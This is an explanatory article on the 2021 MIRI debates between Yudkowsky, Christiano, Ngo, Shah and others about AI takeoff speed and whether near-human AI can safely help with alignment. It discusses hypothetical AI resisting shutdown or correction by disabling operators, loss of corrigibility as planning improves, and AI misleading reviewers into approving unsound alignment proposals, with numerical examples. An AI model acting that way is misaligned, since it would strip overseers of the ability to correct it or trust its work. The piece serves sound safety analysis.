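# The 2021 debate over whether AI would pass through a long human-level period, and how its predictions have fared

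## What was in dispute, and who took part

Between September and November 2021, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI, debated artificial general intelligence (AGI) in chat channels with researchers from several other organisations. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The researchers disagreed about how AI would go from matching people to far exceeding them, how long that would take, and what people could do in the meantime. Between November 2021 and March 2022, MIRI published the logs.

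Participants kept returning to whether people could use AI to help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People could do this before much stronger systems arrive if AI stays near human ability for several years, but if it passes that level in a few weeks, they will have to rely on whatever they worked out beforehand. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised the point in his first exchange with Yudkowsky, on 5 September. He granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult for humans, but he was more hopeful than MIRI, partly because he thought AIs would at some point be doing most of the work.

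### Terms, and three separate questions

The human-level period is the time between AI systems roughly matching skilled people at important work and AI systems far exceeding them. The human range is the span from a novice's performance to that of the best people on a single task. A program can surpass the best people at chess and still be very bad at running a laboratory, so crossing the human range on one task is little evidence of when the human-level period starts.

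Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that far exceeds human ability. On the continuous view, which the participants mostly called slow or soft takeoff, each very powerful system comes after slightly weaker ones that had nearly as much effect. On the fast view, also called hard takeoff, AI's capability or its effects can jump within hours to months. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve AI further. The participants called a very fast version of this "foom". A less extreme milestone in this process is the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do.

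Continuous progress isn't necessarily slow. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress it would have taken to produce the same improvement. An advance that moves some measure as far as the previous ten years did is a ten-year discontinuity. A curve with no such break can still be very steep, and the human-level period would then be short.

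Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, describes the practical stakes roughly as follows. In a slow takeoff, people see what is coming and have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but many competing actors share control, with the usual muddled results. In a fast takeoff, people have little warning and need the theory ready in advance, without trial and error. The one advantage is that whoever has the first such AI controls the process and does not need to persuade anyone else.

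That comparison is mostly about how long the human-level period would last. The practical question also depends on whether AI systems in that period can do useful alignment work and whether people can trust that work. Ten years of human-level AI would help little if the systems wrote excellent software but had no good ideas about alignment. Even good ideas might not help if people could not tell them from subtle errors or from proposals meant to mislead them. A few months might be enough if a great many copies worked quickly and well, so it matters whether one measures the period in calendar time or in the amount of work done.

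The three questions are mixed together in the logs. Paul Christiano, the leading defender of the continuous view, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI mainly about how progress would go and how fast. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether an AI strong enough to make a real difference to alignment would already be too dangerous to use. That dispute is about usefulness and trust, and agreeing on speed would not settle it. In his summary of the Ngo exchanges, Rohin Shah of DeepMind wished more of the debate had been about the claim that narrow AI cannot do better alignment research, which seemed to him "a major crux". He and Yudkowsky discuss that summary in the final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

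### Earlier rounds, 2008 to 2018

Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Most of the exchange took place in November and December, according to Haggstrom (2013). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* describes the question as whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. MIRI later collected all of this in that e-book, which is free and about 730 pages long.

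Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors adding pieces over decades or centuries. He also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. For the same course of events, counting from the first AI of any economic importance can give a very different duration from counting from the first AI able to redesign itself.

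Five years later Yudkowsky tried to treat the subject more formally in a 93-page technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", intended as a compact and hopefully more coherent successor to the 2008 debate. The report takes up the statistician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter machine, which could build a smarter one again. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), the key issue is "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms yield cognitive labour, which can be used to make better minds, and the question is how much more labour those minds yield. If each round returns more than the last, growth runs away; if returns shrink fast enough, it levels off. Yudkowsky proposed that each party write out its assumed return curve,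 so that everyone could check it against evidence such as hominid evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. The report posed this as an open problem.

On the other side, Christiano's February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" became the standard statement of the continuous view. It also gave the dispute a numerical criterion. Christiano expected world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval, and likewise to double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

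The word "complete" is doing real work here. Any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided it isn't shrinking in the other three years. If the intervals could overlap, the prediction would be true almost by definition. The sensible reading is that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. Writing Y(t) for world output at time t, and b for the start of the first year in which output doubles, the criterion is:

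- Y(b + 1) ≥ 2·Y(b), with b the earliest time at which this holds;
- for some earlier time a, Y(a + 4) ≥ 2·Y(a), with a + 4 ≤ b.

Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. For doublings in eight years and two years, the figures are about 9% and 41%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth far faster than the modern world economy has ever had. In the essay, he estimated that the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI would be years, not months or decades.

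The criterion measures the human-level period indirectly, because it tracks the economic effects of AI rather than its abilities. It doesn't show whether AI can do alignment research or whether anyone should believe the results. Yudkowsky was willing to argue on its terms, within limits. When he and Christiano discussed the criterion in their log about the essay, he said that if an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling, he expected no four-year doubling before it, and he called this "massively overdetermined".

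### The participants and what they expected

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was its best-known researcher. He expected economic growth to continue at around 5% a year, with no visible boom, until the world abruptly ended. In his best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point of destroying the world. This was not an estimate of how long AI would stay at human level. During that period, somebody would have to carry out what he called a pivotal act, which means using an early powerful AI to lastingly prevent others from building one that destroys the world. He thought AI development would likely find a core of generality at some stage, a compact ability that works across almost all domains. In a note added to the first log, he asked readers not to describe any one argument as his "main" one,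 because he had fitted his replies to the person he was talking to. His statements in the logs are therefore good evidence of how he answered particular questions, but weaker evidence of what his whole view rested on.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated the first log and broadly shared Yudkowsky's outlook. Some years earlier, he had complained that people used "discontinuity" for views they mistakenly attributed to him. He mainly expected that some newly designed system would improve much faster than existing ones from the start, which does not require a jump in any single system's learning.

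Christiano had left OpenAI earlier in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was less sure of the continuous view than his role in the debate suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In an online comment he put it at about 30% by the output criterion, and at perhaps 10 to 20% for the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was confident that there would be no four-year doubling, while Christiano only thought one more likely than not.

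Ngo said he was fairly uncertain how hard alignment would be, and considered a broad range of possibilities. He thought there was probably a large gap between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world, and that AIs in that gap could help with alignment. When Shah summarised this as a claim about "narrow AI", Ngo corrected him, saying he meant every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some general ones. His position therefore depends much less on a slow takeoff than Christiano's does, though it still requires developers to have some time with systems in the gap.

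Shah, who also edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require reasoning about consequences and that this kind of reasoning is frightening. He expected AI to develop it gradually, as its shallow rules of thumb became less shallow, whereas he understood Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. He was guardedly optimistic, thinking it "non-trivially probable" that imperfect safety methods would hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act.

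Three of the other participants had ties to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst there, had written the "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AGI by comparing the computation used in AI training with estimates for brains and evolution. Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-chief executive, defended that report in writing. Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, advised Open Philanthropy and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His view does not fit either label well, because he doubted that AGI would come with a massive algorithmic leap but expected "wildly accelerating progress" as AI contributed to its own development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of work on existential risk, mostly questioned Yudkowsky about how an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop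 doing so.

### The record

The conversations took place on a Discord server that MIRI set up for them. *2021 MIRI Conversations* presents the logs in chronological order. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted them, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. The preface to the first log says that the editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and moved some messages for clarity. It says they also removed the names of people who preferred not to appear, but cut nothing else of substance. The logs are therefore good evidence of what people said in argument, often quickly and at length, but they are not carefully prepared position papers.

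The table follows MIRI's index, which dates each log by its conversation.

| Conversation, 2021 | Log | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Pivotal acts, and whether AI able to perform one can be safe |
| 14 September | Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | Whether Yudkowsky's concepts yield predictions |
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | Slow against fast takeoff |
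| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | How a powerful AI might reason and turn on its operators |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress | What the two models of takeoff predict |
| 21–22 September | Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Trend extrapolation and economic effects |
| 22–24 September | More Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
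| 23 September – 2 October | Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | General rules for forecasting technology |
| 25 September | Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | Narrow AI in scientific research |
| 4 October | Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | Shallow cognition against deep generality |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | Near-term predictions; human evolution |
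| 6–14 November | Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | Why alignment might generalise less readily than capability |

Two written pieces belong to the same exchange: a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacked the biological-anchors method, and Karnofsky's reply of 23 December.

The logs were published some time after the conversations took place. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked on 20 and 21 September, but the post is dated 25 November on GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. The last log came out on 2 March 2022. The editors also placed later comments and emails among the September messages, marking them with their own dates. For example, Yudkowsky's request about summaries appears at the start of the 5 September conversation, but he wrote it on 6 November. Anyone checking a forecast against events therefore needs the date on the individual message.

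## Could an AI weak enough to be safe be strong enough to help? September to November 2021

Early in their first conversation, on 5 September, Yudkowsky told Ngo that whoever builds AGI first will have to use it for a pivotal act. His stock example was to build self-replicating nanomachines, release them into the open air and have them melt every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He said he had no plan to do this, and used the example to convey how powerful the act has to be and how far outside ordinary politics. Ngo proposed that they discuss a different act, using AI to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can".

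Yudkowsky answered that having an AI solve alignment would take "extreme levels of alignment and operating in extremely dangerous regimes". He already considered an AI that designs nanomachines lethally dangerous, and he thought it even more dangerous for an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, as solving alignment would require. He argued that anyone who could make an AI safe enough for that would do better to first use a less thoroughly aligned AI for some other pivotal act. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his own conclusion depended on it.

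Three days later Yudkowsky made the argument more briefly. He could think of only one way a mind barely smarter than a human could end the danger, which was to build a friendly AI. He had once tried to organise people to do this. He called handing the project to an AI "full-blown chicken-and-egg", because that AI would already have to be aligned.

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent little of the first log on direct exchanges like these and most of it on stand-ins such as theorem-proving, nanotechnology and a cat catching a mouse. Ngo started with theorem-proving because it seemed a clearer case than science. He regarded alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky disagreed, except in the sense that alignment involves some science, and thought this might be the real crux. Later that day Ngo admitted that he kept saying "alignment research" but hadn't "been very specific about it".

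Shah and Yudkowsky were more specific in November. Replying to Shah's draft summary of the Ngo exchanges, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because of the work it does, even if it does that work in a narrow way. He wrote that expecting a safely weak system to do work strong enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water", and he considered AI alignment research an extreme example. He challenged Shah to describe such a system concretely. Shah's examples relied on AIs that know a great deal about how activity inside a neural network corresponds to human concepts, which he thought they could learn without being very general or goal-directed. In one example, researchers would use that knowledge for adversarial training, finding cases where a model misbehaves and training it on them. Shah also mentioned literature reviews and faster writing,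 but doubted that these were the point.

Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean very different things. AIs smart enough to give people the equivalent of a textbook from the future would be powerful enough to help, he said, but would kill them. AIs might instead help with literature reviews, which he considered safe but far too weak; if that were enough, he said, people should already be spending $50 million on it. Or researchers might use ordinary training methods to get plain-language translations of what happens inside a network. He had always expected people to try this and fall short, because better transparency would give them stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them but no way to stop it. Shah said he meant the translation work.

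Shah thought alignment was a good deal easier than Yudkowsky did, so he saw value in modest help. Describing the AI had not revealed this disagreement. Whether a human-level AI can do "useful" alignment work depends on how much work is left, and someone who thinks the field needs a few better tools will answer differently from someone who thinks it needs to start again.

### The argument from plan search

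Yudkowsky's objection to AI alignment researchers comes from a more general argument, which he gave in pieces as Ngo asked about it. When Shah published his summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), he presented it as Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue". Put in order, it goes as follows:

1. Once people can build AGI and scale it up to world-destroying levels, only a pivotal act ends the danger.
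2. Every pivotal act that would work needs a plan too hard for people to find. Finding one means searching through possible courses of action for those that lead to a chosen outcome.
3. A search strong enough to find such plans is dangerous by default.
4. Any AI strong enough to end the danger is therefore already hard to align.

The claim about difficulty rests on the observation that if people could carry out a pivotal act with their own abilities, they could do it now. Yudkowsky joked that he could write a perfectly safe program that outputs a plan for saving the world, by having it print an instruction telling Ngo to save it. That program is safe because it does none of the planning. A useful plan must contain something that people could not have worked out themselves, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what the AI had to understand to produce it.

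He called the search for outcomes "consequentialism", a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory. Such a search does not require a mind. He asked people to imagine a faulty time machine, without thoughts or wants, whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. If disabling the people who would switch it off leads to more paperclips, the machine will tend to produce outputs that disable them. On this view, the danger comes from which actions actually lead to the outcome, and explaining the machinery in detail would not remove it.

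Ngo tried to separate planning from acting by imagining a system that takes a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, then writes a plan for people to read. The system would reason about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent thing to build and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that if somebody described the real world as the hypothetical situation, the system would produce plans for the real world. Having people carry out those plans would add little protection if they didn't understand them, just as having a person retype a DNA sequence into an email to a laboratory would add little.

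Ngo then asked whether training could make such a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would use the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

Yudkowsky meant this argument to hold only "by default," and he repeatedly corrected Ngo for writing that something "will" happen or that no training method could avoid it. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about what present methods would find first, and what people could learn in the months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

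That qualification leaves room for AI to help. Work that people could do, but only over decades, does not require a superhuman mind. Many copies of an AI no cleverer than a good researcher might do it much sooner. In his reply about a mind "just barely smarter than a human", Yudkowsky compared the quality of minds but did not address their number or speed. His worry about trust would still apply, though, because people would need some way to know that the copies were doing good work.

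### Where Ngo disagreed

Ngo accepted that a strong enough search for outcomes is dangerous, but mainly disputed that useful research requires one. He thought people could build AIs that understood the world much better than humans but were much less "agentic". By "agentic" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time.

Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing deep from shallow cognition. A shallow pattern works on cases close to the training data, while a deep one also works on cases that look quite different, because it solves many different subproblems at once. He gave the example of driving, where nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well but not blue ones, because the skill is the same. He suspected that research and taking over the world have more in common than people realise, and that people who don't know what the two share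 will predictably overestimate how different they are. Ngo pointed out an opposite bias, which is that people also tend to lump different abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work.

The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Yudkowsky considered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a mass of shallow patterns. He thought a shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach through breadth of memory and depth of search. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have considered finding one the obvious line of research. The two worked out together why science was harder. People have to understand and judge the answers, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to devise experiments, which is itself planning for consequences. Yudkowsky also thought the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which he normally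 regarded as tiny, mattered here. He thought an AI at the lower level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Ngo based his positive case on how humans differ from neural networks. Human brains evolved for survival and rivalry and hardly at all for science. The genome is also too small to pass on much knowledge, so each person must relearn almost everything, which favours general learning ability. Yudkowsky agreed with both points. Ngo inferred that an AI trained mostly to answer questions would lack many traits humans use to pursue goals. He imagined one that does experiments over a few hours or days and understands the data very well, but loses track of what it is doing if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky said such limits were among the precautions he would take, but he didn't expect them to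 hold reliably. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens, still worked at about 4,000.

On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether "consequentialism" predicts much about real systems. Ngo drew a parallel with 2008, when Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement. AI then became far more capable without it, because developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement had been correct and that something else had simply happened first. Ngo said this was his point, because the argument from consequentialism to catastrophe also assumes that nothing else happens first, and he thought the last decade should make people less sure of that. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was quite possible, but said that counting on one that removed this danger was like expecting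 to win the lottery.

Ngo also asked what successful predictions had come from expected utility theory, which describes a decision-maker as weighing outcomes by their value and their probability. Deep theories, he said, usually explain things in unexpected areas. Yudkowsky gave commonplace examples: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, they look for another. He thought the theory was too simple to have surprising successes, and pointed out that natural selection and humans were the only general optimisers anyone could study. Ngo has the stronger argument about confidence, since a theory that fits two known cases should not make anyone nearly certain about a third. But the same shortage of evidence counts against confident forecasts that advanced systems will stay shallow.

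After questioning Yudkowsky, Ngo made his own forecasts in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. AI systems had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding despite being useless at nearly everything else. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He did not expect an AI to be able to design nanomachinery before then, and he thought that only the nanomachinery led to a pivotal act. Superhuman mathematics would therefore not have shown him to be wrong.

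Ngo thought there was a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because an AI that has to memorise more and more patterns must eventually start to understand them more abstractly. He acknowledged that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before he saw the GPT models. Yudkowsky replied that even if the spectrum existed, GPT-like designs might stop well short of human depth. When they spoke again on 4 October, Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky allowed that it was some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", which seemed to him close to Christiano's. He was apparently referring to Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic.

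Ngo's forecast of safe but useful AI depended most on how developers would train it. He distinguished task-based reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for doing well on bounded tasks, from open-ended reinforcement learning, which he thought produced most of the danger. He thought open-ended training was a long way off, because real-world feedback on long projects arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that keeping tasks bounded might help, but was indifferent to the human feedback that Ngo also wanted. He did not expect a shortage of environments, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one. Beth Barnes, commenting on an earlier draft, thought that predicting the world and influencing it might share more subtasks than Ngo assumed.

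Ngo also had doubts about pivotal acts, and said that the framing "builds in doom by default". He suggested that AI might help the United States and China monitor AGI projects, or produce demonstrations of danger frightening enough to make leaders slow AI development. Yudkowsky thought monitoring was politically unrealistic, and wrote that sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst domain for trying to align an AI. They then set geopolitics aside, so Ngo never fully defended a route to safety without a pivotal act.

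### Soares's laser

On 12 September Soares wrote up what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to convey. A plan fails if its steps work against each other. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. A plan that avoids all such losses looks as if it came from a single consistent preference. Soares compared such a plan to a laser, in which the photons all line up.

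Soares used the beam analogy to argue that corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, conflicts with what makes a plan powerful. If the beam has to hit a small, distant target, the plan needs a way to refocus it, because there may be fog, and a way to correct its direction, because there may be mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like fog, and people who change its goals are like mirrors. People want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create. If he is right, corrigibility will not come automatically with greater ability, and a developer who adds it will be working against the rest of the system.

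Yudkowsky liked the analogy. As evidence, he cited workshops where people spent days trying to describe a powerful system that would let its operators shut it down without steering them into doing so, and every proposal failed. Those failures suggest that the problem is hard, but they don't show that the two properties are incompatible. Neither does the example of the oranges, since a consistent preference can be for almost anything. Shah later objected that both this discussion and MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility imposed corrigibility from outside on a system that already had some other goal, when one could instead look for a goal that was itself corrigible.

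Soares saw that Ngo could accept the whole analogy and still hold that people can save the world without lasers. Soares expected a "phase shift" between systems that memorise huge numbers of shallow patterns and systems that plan in this coherent way, with the hard alignment problems coming after it. He thought shallow systems would neither kill people nor save them, so he spent almost no effort on aligning them, although he admitted that GPT had surprised him.

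Over the same days, 2 to 13 September, he was also commenting on Joseph Carlsmith's report "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?". MIRI recommends those comments as a good distillation of its leadership's views on when AGI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is. On 14 September he asked Ngo and Yudkowsky whether people should expect a human-level stage, "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition", which they could study and learn to align so that they would be ready for the scary kind. How long such a stage might last is partly a question about takeoff, but if the important problems appear only after his phase shift, even years of work with shallow systems would teach people little about them.

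### Why good behaviour might not carry over

In the November log, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed what people could learn from such a stage. Shah suggested training an AI in a wide range of situations that people can judge well. For instance, it might answer messages on the internet, and users would say which replies were good while the AI was still too weak to manipulate them. Yudkowsky replied that a pivotal act lies far outside anything in that training. "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail", he said.

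Shah asked why an AI that succeeded in safe situations should fail in unfamiliar ones. He agreed that the earlier success was no guarantee, but argued that unfamiliarity alone was no reason to predict failure. Yudkowsky would rightly reject a claim that an AI trained to drive blue cars must drive red ones badly. Shah thought that if what people want is a natural enough concept, an AI might learn it from the safe examples.

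Yudkowsky explained this by saying that good planning has a simple underlying structure that works wherever it is applied. Humans evolved on the savannah, but their planning ability also got them to the Moon. He saw no similar structure that would hold goals in place. Natural selection optimised humans very hard for passing on their genes, yet humans have no built-in desire to do that. If corrigibility also works against strong planning, as the laser analogy suggests, a system that becomes better at planning is even more likely to lose its corrigibility.

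Developers also could not simply correct the failure with more training, because someone has to survive a superintelligent system's first bad output to label it as bad. Even if they do, they may have no good outputs to reward, or be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Shah's counterexample was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the AI treats what people want as unknown and learns about it from what they do. Such an AI has reason to ask questions and to be careful with irreversible actions, and it still plans coherently. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows which starting assumptions would lead the AI from those observations to what people really want. With the wrong assumptions, he said, a weak version would still grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, but a strong version would pursue something else. If anybody did find the right assumptions,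 the AI would not need to be corrigible. Soares added that corrigibility is meant to let people survive getting the first attempt wrong. Shah accepted that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean something different, a process by which an AI finds out what to aim for.

For the human-level period, this means that years of good behaviour from AI assistants are good evidence about assistants of that strength but much weaker evidence about their successors. The assistants could still be useful, because an assistant that stays within the range where people can judge it doesn't need an alignment that carries over to superintelligence, although the methods it helps to invent must carry over.

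### An AI that proposes alignment schemes

Suppose a developer trains an AI to propose alignment schemes. The AI reads papers and experimental results for a few hours, writes ten pages describing a new training method, and stops. Researchers study the proposal, and the developer rewards the AI when they approve.

This is close to the bounded training that Ngo favoured. The AI gains nothing from plans that extend beyond the session, and ten pages leave limited room for manipulation. Its proposals improve mostly because it learns more about neural networks. It could become much better than people at this work and still be unable to pursue a goal for a week. Researchers can use small models to test the schemes they approve, and discard those that fail.

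Yudkowsky would ask how the AI selects what to write. It is rewarded for approval, which is an outcome in the world that depends on human readers. Ngo had anticipated this objection on 8 September, when he said that feedback on plans may produce plans that get very good feedback instead of very good plans. While the AI is weak, researchers can spot its mistakes, but its ideas are no better than their own. Once it is strong, they can no longer check its ideas, and its training has rewarded any idea they approved, good or bad. Yudkowsky expected many clever ideas to work at subhuman levels and fail in a superintelligence, so tests on small models would help less than they seem to.

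A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the checking. Yudkowsky told Shah that about 5% of ideas usually work. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound, and researchers approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. They approve 45 sound proposals and 95 unsound ones, so about 32% of what they approve is sound. If the AI learns to write so persuasively that they approve half of the unsound proposals, that share falls to about 9%. If 30% of a better AI's proposals are sound, the share is about 79% when reviewers approve 10% of the unsound ones, but only about 44% when the AI can mislead them into approving half.

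An AI that improves at alignment research thus helps only if its ideas improve faster than its ability to pass off bad ones. On Ngo's argument, developers can influence which improves faster through the tasks they choose, because skill at persuading reviewers is partly separate from skill at research and can grow at a different rate. On Yudkowsky's argument, both skills draw on the same general ability, so training that produces a great deal of one will also produce the other.

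## The case for a gradual crossover and the case for a threshold, September 2021

Even if Ngo was right that people could safely use AIs well short of world-destroying ability, they would need some time with those AIs before stronger ones arrived. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how long that period would last. On the afternoon of 14 September, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky read Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" and typed his objections as he went. Christiano joined him at 10:15 that evening, and they talked until after midnight. They returned to the subject with Cotra on 20 and 21 September.

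### How AI output overtakes human output

Christiano started from the fact that people build AI to be useful. They spend money and talent on whatever most limits its usefulness, and they make the easiest improvements first. After enough people have done this for long enough, no single improvement makes a very large difference. Christiano agreed that one missing trick can take an individual project from not working to working. He thought this happened all the time, but not at the frontier, where people have already found the easy improvements.

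The essay makes the same point about investment. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody else to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits for those six months.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would pass quickly from much worse than humans to much better. He thought it likely that "we will move slowly through the human range on many tasks", though he was unsure whether they could turn this into a bet. For instance, he expected coding assistants to improve in small steps.

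That forecast is about separate tasks. To estimate how long the human-level period would last, Christiano applied the same reasoning to the task of improving AI. AI systems would first help with this a little, then more, until they matched the human researchers at the crossover point. He expected AI to be improving about as fast at that point as it had been just before, since humans had been doing most of the work until then. The next doubling of AI's impact would take something like a year, not weeks.

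Christiano defended this by asking Yudkowsky about an AI that, working alone, takes over from human researchers when it can double its own capability in ten seconds. Why did it not take over earlier, when doubling took a year? If AI's speed at this work rises continuously from far below the human speed to far above it, at some point the two are roughly equal, and from then on AI does most of the work. He repeated the point in a LessWrong comment after MIRI published the log, writing that if AI-driven improvement were much faster than human-driven improvement at the takeover, "you would have seen a takeover earlier instead".

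AI speeds up progress at the crossover because its contribution adds to the human one. When the two contributions are equal, progress is about twice as fast as it would be with humans alone, so a doubling that used to take a year takes six months. On 21 September Christiano gave a sequence for AI output of four doublings that take a year each, followed by doublings that take 6 months, 3 months and so on once AI takes over.

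The later doublings take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which adds up to 12, so on these numbers everything after the takeover fits into a single year. AI output reaches eight times the human level after ten and a half months. Counting from when AI output was half the human level adds another year, for a total of two. The doublings can't keep getting shorter forever, but nearly all of the 12 months has passed before that makes much difference.

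Another way to measure that year is by how much research AI does in it. Suppose that AI's rate of research output doubles on this schedule, starting level with all the human researchers in the field. In the first six months, AI does about 72% of the work those researchers do in a year. It does the same amount in the next three months, and again in the six weeks after that, because each period is half as long but AI works twice as fast. By the time AI's rate of output is four times the human level, it has done about 1.4 years' worth of the field's work. Developers would have to divide that work between alignment and everything else, including making AI stronger. Later doublings add more work, but systems well above human level do it.

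In this series, AI and human researchers are pure substitutes, each working separately on the same problem, and earlier AI has had no physical effect on the economy. Christiano called that combination the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him, rather unlikely but at least coherent, and did not present the series as his central forecast. He thought AI and humans together would probably be faster than AI alone, so AI would speed up research noticeably before it could take over. He also allowed that a large and accelerating rise in human investment near the end could shorten the last of the one-year doublings.

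Yudkowsky asked what would count as AI doubling the speed of AI research, and whether it would count if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including its actual bottlenecks. If human gatekeepers came to limit that output, AI would never double it and he would have been wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. In that case, capability could rise smoothly while the effects jumped. The crossover argument therefore depends on people using AI for research more or less as soon as it is worth using.

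They also disagreed about whether anyone can measure this speed. Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how the quality of AI output changes when investment stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a cool thing to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano conceded that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about. This is a weakness in the argument, because AI might be far ahead of people at writing code while far behind at choosing experiments. It would then match human researchers on different parts of the job at different dates, and the last part it matched could set the date of the crossover.

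### Smooth inputs and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first. Whatever happens, he said, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed the way. But Christiano's essay went on to argue that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect on the world, which Yudkowsky called "a massively invalid reasoning step".

Yudkowsky reasoned that technology affects the world in two steps, from technology to cognition and from cognition to impact, and that neither step has to be smooth. An earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 insights that a later one needs and still have much less than 95% of its ability. Even with 95% of the ability, it may have less than a tenth of the effect. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and of a cryptocurrency that came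 a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. He cared most about the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

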